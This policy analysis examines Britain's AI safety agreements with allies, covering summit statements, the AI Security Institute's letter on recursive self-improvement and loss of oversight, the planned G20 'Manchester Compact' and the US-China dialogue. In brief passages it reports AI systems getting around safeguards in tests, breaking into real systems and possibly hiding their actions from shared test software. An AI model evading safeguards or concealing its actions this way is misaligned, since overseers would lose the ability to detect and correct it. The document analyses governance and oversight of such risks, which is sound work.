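According to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025), Britain and Canada reached an agreement around the G7 leaders' summit in Alberta in June 2025 that included a partnership between their two institutes and a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The two countries agreed on more about safety with each other than the whole G7 did that week. However, the agreement was between leaders rather than ministers, and the G7 summit was not one of the AI summits.

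AI summits have been less useful for concluding agreements. Of Britain's main agreements with the six partners, only the Canadian one of May 2024 came in the same week as an AI summit. Ministers concluded the American and Australian memoranda and the Canadian renewal on separate visits. The AI Security Institute's joint statement with Germany, which is not one of the six, also came outside a summit, on 30 June 2026, more than four months after the New Delhi summit. Ministers also talk privately at summits, often without any record, so the list of agreements understates how much they use summits.

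The New Delhi summit was mainly about access to AI and its use in development. More than 80 governments endorsed its declaration, including Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris. The New Delhi text was easier to accept partly because it relied on voluntary measures.

Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Burnham's office did not mention Geneva when it set out his timetable for an agreement on AI. Britain should probably agree with Switzerland which meeting will cover which questions, because the same officials would have to draft the texts for both.

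### After the refusal in Paris

Around 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement in February 2025. It dealt with access, sustainability, jobs and AI market concentration, and only noted the safety commitments that companies had made at earlier summits. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American government gave no detailed public explanation for not signing, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American companies.

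Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. Britain wanted the text to say more about some risks, while Vance wanted governments to regulate less. The British government's next step gives its explanation some support. On 14 February, three days after the summit, it renamed its institute and gave it a team to study criminal misuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers must have planned this before they arrived in Paris, so national security was already their priority. But the change also suited the Trump administration, so it is hard to separate Britain's concern for national security from a wish to side with Washington.

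Britain still joined separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. It also kept working with France despite their disagreement over the summit text. The British and French institutes made their partnership official that July, and both took part in the network's tests of AI agents the same month. Britain and the United States had both refused to back the text, but Washington still suspended their technology deal ten months after the summit.

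### The leaders' statement at the UN

Leaders launched a statement on frontier AI at the UN in New York on Monday 21 September 2026. Karadeglija dates it to Tuesday, the day of Trump's speech, but AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), was already online on Monday evening, New York time. The statement therefore came before Trump's speech and was not a reply to it.

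They wrote that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. Information Age reports that they wanted AI to remain under human control and developers to follow international law. They also described a possible international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". One threshold might be the ability to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without help. If a new model reached it in testing, governments would meet to decide what to do.

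Like the Seoul ministers' plan, the idea depends on thresholds that governments still have not agreed on. They would also need to trust whoever ran the test. The institutes' joint exercises could help with both problems, though the institutes have so far struggled to agree even on how to grade a chatbot's answers.

The seven parties were divided over the statement:

| Party | Position | Evidence |
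|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Reports name Anthony Albanese |
| Canada | Signed | Reports name Mark Carney |
| European Union | Signed, through the Commission | Reports name the Commission |
| United Kingdom | Probably did not sign | Not among the signatories that reports name |
| France | Probably did not sign | Same |
| Japan | Probably did not sign | Same |
| United States | Almost certainly did not sign | Trump rejected international control the next day |

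The British, French and Japanese entries are somewhat uncertain because the two news reports that list signatories name only nine of about 20. Journalists would probably have mentioned Britain or France before Ireland, though, and Information Age describes the group as "middle powers". Burnham also had a reason not to sign. He was about to offer Britain as an honest broker between countries that disagree about AI, and signing the day before would have put him on one side.

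The statement calls for binding safety measures, according to AFP, but has no legal force itself. On the institution, the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" the idea. The General Assembly could set up such a body, as it did in 2025 with a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but it could not force the United States or China to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose obligations, but both countries have a veto there.

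Some politicians wanted to go further. Albanese called for a pact between the United States and China similar to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the former British minister Darren Jones proposed a new treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that no country could tackle the risks alone but did not take up the idea of a treaty.

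### The institute's letter of November 2026

The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published their letter the next day. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

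Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs the next. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia gives some of the figures behind the warning. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

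These figures come largely from the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic had not recorded any fully automatic development of a new model. The directors also said progress might slow down because developers could run short of computing power or new training data, and because AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. But they argued that even partial automation is risky. If AI agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

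According to the letter, companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The British and American institutes' joint tests in 2024 took place shortly before each model's release. If a company has already spent six months using a model to design its successor, a test at that point comes late, and an unreleased model might not be tested at all. Future agreements on testing should therefore cover models that companies use internally. None of the texts Britain has published with its six partners clearly covers them.

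### Burnham's response

Burnham discussed the letter on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails" and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street.

Burnham had practical reasons to act quickly. The previous week, an attack that he said AI tools had enabled had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. British cyber officials had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown.

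The contacts reported alongside Burnham's response were with companies. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. Downing Street did not mention a call to any of the six partners. Burnham or his ministers may have made some privately, but if not, the companies heard directly about his concerns before Britain's closest allies did.

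The first ministerial trip after the letter was to India. On 3 December Narayan said in Delhi that Britain would use the G20 to bring countries together on common principles and technical standards, and that Britain and India could lead the way, according to Asianet Newsable. India is a sensible choice because it chaired the G20 in 2023 and has good relations with many countries outside Western alliances. But Britain has far less experience of testing models with India than with the United States or Japan, so India's help would be mostly diplomatic.

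The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Downing Street calls them "international standards for discussion". Inc. Russia describes them as draft voluntary standards for the industry on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risks. They will therefore be British proposals until other governments accept them, and companies could ignore them even then.

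### What a G20 presidency can decide

Burnham first announced his plan at the UN in September, promising to seek one set of global principles and standards. According to Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*, he said these should secure the transparency and access needed to prepare for AI and make its development safe. By November the plan was called the "Manchester Compact" and had a deadline, the G20 leaders' meeting in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

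The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the presidency does much of the organising for a year. Britain will be able to:

- choose the priorities and make AI the first of them;
- chair the meetings of officials, ministers and leaders;
- write the first drafts;
- invite other countries, companies and experts;
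- ask bodies such as the OECD to prepare studies.

These powers are considerable, and a presidency can even try to keep a member away, as Trump did when he announced that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. But Britain can't outvote other members or make them carry out what they have agreed, because G20 texts depend on consensus and are not legally binding.

The consensus rule is somewhat flexible. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and refused to join its declaration, which the other leaders adopted anyway, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Burnham could try the same in Manchester, but the Johannesburg text on AI was mostly about development and trustworthy data, which other countries can work on without the United States. An agreement that let independent experts check frontier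 developers would mean little if the United States, where most of those developers are based, had rejected it.

The G20 has worked on AI for years, with modest results. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no mention of an AI race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as a sign that the group has deliberately protected cooperation on AI from other disputes. But governments that have to agree on every sentence would probably leave out talk of rivalry whatever they were doing at home. The most concrete result he mentions is the set of non-binding AI principles that the G20 took from the OECD in 2019.

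Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, set a more encouraging example in 2009. He won support for stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and Burnham hopes to follow his model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. But Burnham is asking governments to act mainly on a forecast, whereas the crisis Brown faced had already cost every member a great deal of money.

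### The Carolina Principles

Burnham will also inherit the "Carolina Principles", an American text that G20 ministers endorsed at their Chapel Hill meeting in early September 2026. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption in Miami. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles encourage governments to set separate rules for each sector, to consider what is lost by delaying new products and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all the G20 nations, including China and Russia, had agreed.

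Less than three weeks later, Australia, Canada and the European Commission signed the UN statement about a possible new international institution. The two positions are compatible if the Carolina Principles apply only to regulators within each country. More likely, some governments accepted the American text because it was non-binding and a public quarrel with the host would have gained them little. Britain should expect members to treat the Manchester Compact the same way if it contains only principles.

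The American text encourages governments and companies to work together on vetting new technologies, which UK AISI already does without being a regulator. Burnham could therefore propose that every G20 country use such an institute, or share one with others, and claim with some justification that he was building on the principles. It would be much harder to include a right for testers to see a model when its developer refuses.

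The table compares Burnham's four guardrails with what already exists and suggests what the compact would have to add.

| Guardrail | What exists | What the compact could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Research and joint tests by the institutes | An agreed test of whether people can actually stop a system |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process | A deadline, and an office in each country to receive reports |
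| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Voluntary access, which companies can withdraw | Access on fixed terms, including to models in internal use |
| AI is a force for good and kept from bad actors | Shared cyber warnings and national export controls | An agreed list of forbidden uses |

The last guardrail may cause the most disagreement. Most G20 governments would agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they disagree on which states count as bad actors. Business Standard reports that Chinese state media accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. A list of forbidden uses, such as making biological weapons, would avoid the question of who should have access.

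Britain also has to decide how many countries it needs. A senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain would have to build something close to a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos. The same report says Burnham will probably avoid any major public move in Miami and begin private talks there instead. The six relationships could be most useful at this stage. Britain could agree on a detailed text with Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the EU early in 2027, and find out privately which parts the United States would tolerate. The group would then bring a tested proposal to the G20, though China and India might resent a draft that others had already settled.

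### International agreement before a British law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later it had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. By early December 2026 the government was in effect putting an international agreement first. Downing Street's announcement of 30 November included a plan for the G20 but no bill on frontier AI. In it, the government did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill would protect possible victims of AI-assisted attacks but would not give anyone the right to test a model.

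This order makes sense partly because a company that disliked a British law could delay its products in Britain. Common rules would make that less attractive, because the company would face similar demands elsewhere. A British law might also need rewriting if the G20 later agreed on different standards.

But the government could wait a long time, because the earliest date for the compact is November 2027 and each country would then have to put it into effect. Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit. As chair of the negotiations, Britain would also be in the awkward position of asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not require at home.

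The government could start with a short bill rather than a full AI law. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents to UK AISI and give the institute access to models above an agreed level of capability. The reporting duty would be easier, since Burnham already wants it in the compact and it would not delay any product. Compulsory access would be more likely to anger Washington, so ministers might reasonably delay it until they know what the United States will accept.

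## Whether agreements among allies can reduce the risks of AI

A British law on access to models would reach only companies that do business in Britain, which is one reason ministers want partners. The case that agreements with allies can reduce the risks of AI has four premises:

1. Allies can share sensitive information.
2. Shared information improves their tests.
3. Better tests change what companies or governments do.
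4. Other states take up what the allies agree.

An ally can use sensitive information to improve a test only if it receives that information, and a better test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The fourth premise matters less at first because people in most countries use the same few models. A fault that a developer corrects after a test in London is also corrected for users in Nairobi.

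### Sharing secrets

Governments share secrets more easily in small groups, because each extra member could leak them. Five Eyes has exchanged intelligence for decades, and Britain and Canada now intend to use its channels for sensitive reports on AI. Memoranda suit this work because they are informal. Charles Lipson explained in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments prefer informal agreements when they want to act quickly, avoid publicity and be able to change course.

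Much of the most sensitive information belongs to developers, and even a close ally's government may stop them from sharing it. Britain, a member of Five Eyes, had to wait for access in September 2026, reportedly at the US government's request. France and Japan, which are not members, have little reason to expect better treatment.

Governments can exchange their own test methods and warnings without a company's consent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found a range of ways for UK AISI and the EU's AI Office to work together despite their different roles. It distinguishes collaboration, in which staff from both bodies work on one problem, from coordination, in which each body adapts its own activities to the other's. Coordination should require the two bodies to share far less confidential information.

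There is good evidence that allies can share intelligence, but it is still mostly an expectation that they will regularly share unpublished findings about a named company's model.

### Improving the tests

The institutes' joint exercises are the best evidence for the second premise. By comparing results, the institutes found that AI judges often accepted bad answers and that some costly test settings made little difference. Other testers also benefit when an institute publishes its tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation software.

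Shared methods can also spread mistakes. If ten institutes use the same software and it misses a way for agents to hide their actions, all ten could pass the same dangerous model, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the model is safe. The institutes can reduce this risk by running some tests separately before comparing findings, as the British and American teams did in 2024. This costs more, and a small institute may not be able to afford its own methods.

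The premise that agreements among allies can reduce the risks of AI is probably the best supported of the four, but the published evidence mostly shows that cooperation makes test scores more consistent and testing cheaper. Sharing alone won't show whether a model that scores well will behave well in real use, which is a harder question.

### Acting on the results

Testing does lead to some changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and developers have an obvious interest in fixing faults that criminals could exploit. But the institute did most of this work under its own arrangements with companies, so the record is much better evidence for the value of testing than for the value of agreements among allies.

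It is also unclear whether a company would accept a long delay because of a test result. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to the Associated Press. This suggests that developers will accept some delay, but the report does not link the decision to a government test. No government appears to have published a case in which a joint test stopped a release.

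Research on international agreements gives another reason for caution. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep their promises because those promises require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Several of the British texts on AI fit this description, especially where the governments promise only to "explore" something.

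A weak agreement may still be useful after a crisis. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy think tank, argued in March that the political economy of AI makes international coordination nearly impossible, because the main players want different things. It advised states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to push for coordination afterwards. Allies that already have common test methods and know whom to call could act faster than governments starting from nothing. But this would help only after some of the harm had occurred, and only if they could recover from the crisis.

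Developers fix faults that testers find, but there is little sign that allied agreements have changed any of the developers' larger decisions. The third premise is therefore partly an expectation.

### Whether standards spread

The Financial Action Task Force is an encouraging precedent. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its 16 original members issued forty recommendations the next year. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to the recommendations, even though they are not a treaty.

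Much of the task force's influence came from pressure. In 2000 it began to name places that fell short of its standards. Banks elsewhere tend to check payments from a listed country more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that this pressure led governments to change their laws. The task force also responded quickly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, extending its recommendations to terrorist financing within two months.

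Anti-money laundering policy has had much less success against crime. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. The figure is rough because criminals hide their finances, but it suggests that nearly every country can adopt a standard without solving the problem.

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement did not spread. The United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Canada and six other countries negotiated it as a binding treaty against fake goods and online piracy. The talks were largely secret and did not include China or India, though other countries could have joined later. Many Europeans feared that it would restrict internet users, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39. It needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified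 it.

The non-binding money laundering rules succeeded and the binding counterfeiting treaty failed, so legal form cannot be the whole explanation. Countries that ignored the rules suffered for it, while those that stayed out of the treaty lost very little. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus modelled groups of countries that cut emissions and found a similar pattern. Without a penalty for outsiders, the groups stayed small or achieved little, while even a modest tariff on outsiders' goods could bring many of them in.

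AI safety institutes have spread even though countries face no penalty for not having one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The Cabinet Office says that under the November 2026 statement with Norway, UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would also share good practice in testing, including on cybersecurity, with help from the two countries' cyber agencies. Governments open institutes because they want the expertise, but they have much less reason to copy a rule that might annoy a developer or delay a product.

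Allies could use their own spending to give developers a reason to accept safety tests. Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia could agree to buy frontier models for public services only from developers that allow independent tests before release. A developer that refused would lose large contracts. But a health service or an army that already relied on the developer's model might not be able to go without it for long. Allies have yet to try something like this, and while there is evidence that AI safety institutes spread from country to country, there is none yet that standards will.

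### The companies are mostly American

Allies that make an agreement without the United States are mostly customers of American developers, but if the United States joins, the agreement can promise only what the US government accepts. *Capability club*, published in February 2026 by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that the United States and China together host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries.

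Washington can also control who uses the models. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes European alarm that temporary American limits on access to new models were apparently at the president's sole discretion. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) quotes the Labour MP Emily Darlington, who regards dependence on large American or Chinese companies as a vulnerability for the same reason.

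Depending on a partner may also change what an ally asks for. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain moved away from AI safety in 2025 to align itself with new American priorities. This slightly overstates the shift, because UK AISI went on testing frontier models for many of the same dangers. But an election in a partner country can change the purpose of an agreement even if its text stays the same.

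The objection applies less to the EU, which can fine an American developer and demand access to its models. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia could pass similar laws for their own markets. The United States therefore has most of the power over the companies, but how much other governments have depends partly on what they are willing to risk.

#### What middle powers could do

In January 2026, Mark Carney urged middle powers (influential states other than the United States and China) to build coalitions "with partners who share enough common ground to act together" (quoted in Hague, 2026). William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wants new networks of this kind alongside reformed international institutions and stronger national capabilities.

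Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) applies the idea to Britain. It describes Britain as noticeably absent from the September statement on frontier AI that Norway and Finland led. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who signed at the launch, none of them from Britain, France, Japan, the United States or China. Other leaders can still add their names.

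The think tank accepts that the statement is only a call to action, but sees it as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need. It thinks Britain could strengthen its position by pushing allies to coordinate and by leading on AI security. It also notes that Narayan's October plans included considering legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Several allies could pass the same reporting duty without American permission, and companies would then have one form to fill in and governments would receive comparable reports.

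Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) is more cautious about what such a coalition can do alone. It describes the G20 presidency as a chance for Britain to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part. The two articles are compatible if ministers use the coalition to prepare and bargain, but not if they treat it as a substitute for involving the two countries that build most of the models.

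According to Enikos, a person familiar with the British plans told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But even the preparation could be slow. The same account compares the idea to the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, which after nearly two years had still not put its planned post-war security arrangements in place.

Some researchers think middle powers should build frontier models together. A jointly owned model would give its members access that no foreign president could withdraw. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could compete if they pooled their computing power. Uppsala University (2026) suggests starting with a few countries that share costs and decisions, and expanding as their institutions mature. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon electricity and research talent.

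The project would reduce dependence more reliably than it would reduce the risk from dangerous models. It would add another developer to the race, one that might be under pressure to cut corners to catch up. Its owners could insist on thorough outside testing, but they would also be judging a product on which they had spent billions.

Middle powers also find it hard to stay together. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings takes this as evidence that countries fall back on Washington-led frameworks when they have not built their own. According to ECFR's *Middle powerhouse*, Britain has a particular problem because it is outside the EU, cannot rely on American support and is too small to resist pressure alone.

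### China is absent

China is not part of any of the six relationships, and none of the agreements would stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. An agreement that slowed only the allies' companies could even let less careful developers take the lead, which is the most serious American argument against limits.

The US-China dialogue announced in September 2026 tests this objection. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that the next exchange was due by November.

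The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a wider agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in China in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government appears to have published a record of a November session of the dialogue itself.

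So the claim that China will not discuss AI risks is wrong, or at least out of date. But discussing risks is very different from accepting limits. The published texts set no limits and do not provide for inspections, and an unwritten promise about military decisions is very hard to check. The dialogue would be better evidence of cooperation if either side used it to report an incident that embarrassed it.

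In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím advised governments to gather the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. For frontier AI, those countries might be just the United States and China, which would exclude Britain. The two set up their dialogue without the allies, and no published agreement gives Britain a right to learn what they discuss.

Allied work could still be useful to the two governments. To exchange testing practices, they need methods worth sharing, and American officials learned some of what they know about testing by working with the British. Allies can also examine many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the developers have published the weights.

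Britain could also talk to China directly. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged David Lammy, then foreign secretary, to do so when he visited Beijing in October 2024. China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration a year earlier, so the talks could start from that text. They would have to be limited to subjects such as incident warnings, since both sides would worry about revealing how to attack or copy a model.

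The objection therefore shows that allied agreements cannot control AI worldwide, but it is not an argument against using them to find faults in the models that allies and their citizens use.

### Countries without a seat

An AI-assisted attack could shut down a hospital in a country that has no testing institute and no part in allied talks. That country's government would have had no say in which risks the institutes tested for or whom they warned. Leaving such countries out is unfair and can also make the tests worse, since mistakes like those in grading Kiswahili answers are harder to spot without people who speak the language.

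In their September call, world leaders gave this problem more weight than most of the British agreements do. They asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". The signatories included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, but the first list had no leader from Latin America or India.

Defenders of small groups can reply that a few governments have to go first and can admit others later. Burnham has already offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. But the founders have usually written the rules by the time others join, and some countries will refuse to join for that reason, a weakness the counterfeiting treaty also had.

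Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that strengthening existing institutions and the coordination between them is the most realistic way to govern AI globally. They call these institutions a "regime complex", meaning a set of separate bodies whose work overlaps. Allies could follow this advice by bringing their test methods to UN and standards bodies while the methods are still drafts that other governments can change.

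Some information will have to stay within a small group, because an attacker could learn how to exploit a weakness from a detailed warning about it. The institutes could still tell other governments which services are at risk and how to protect them, much as national cyber agencies already do.
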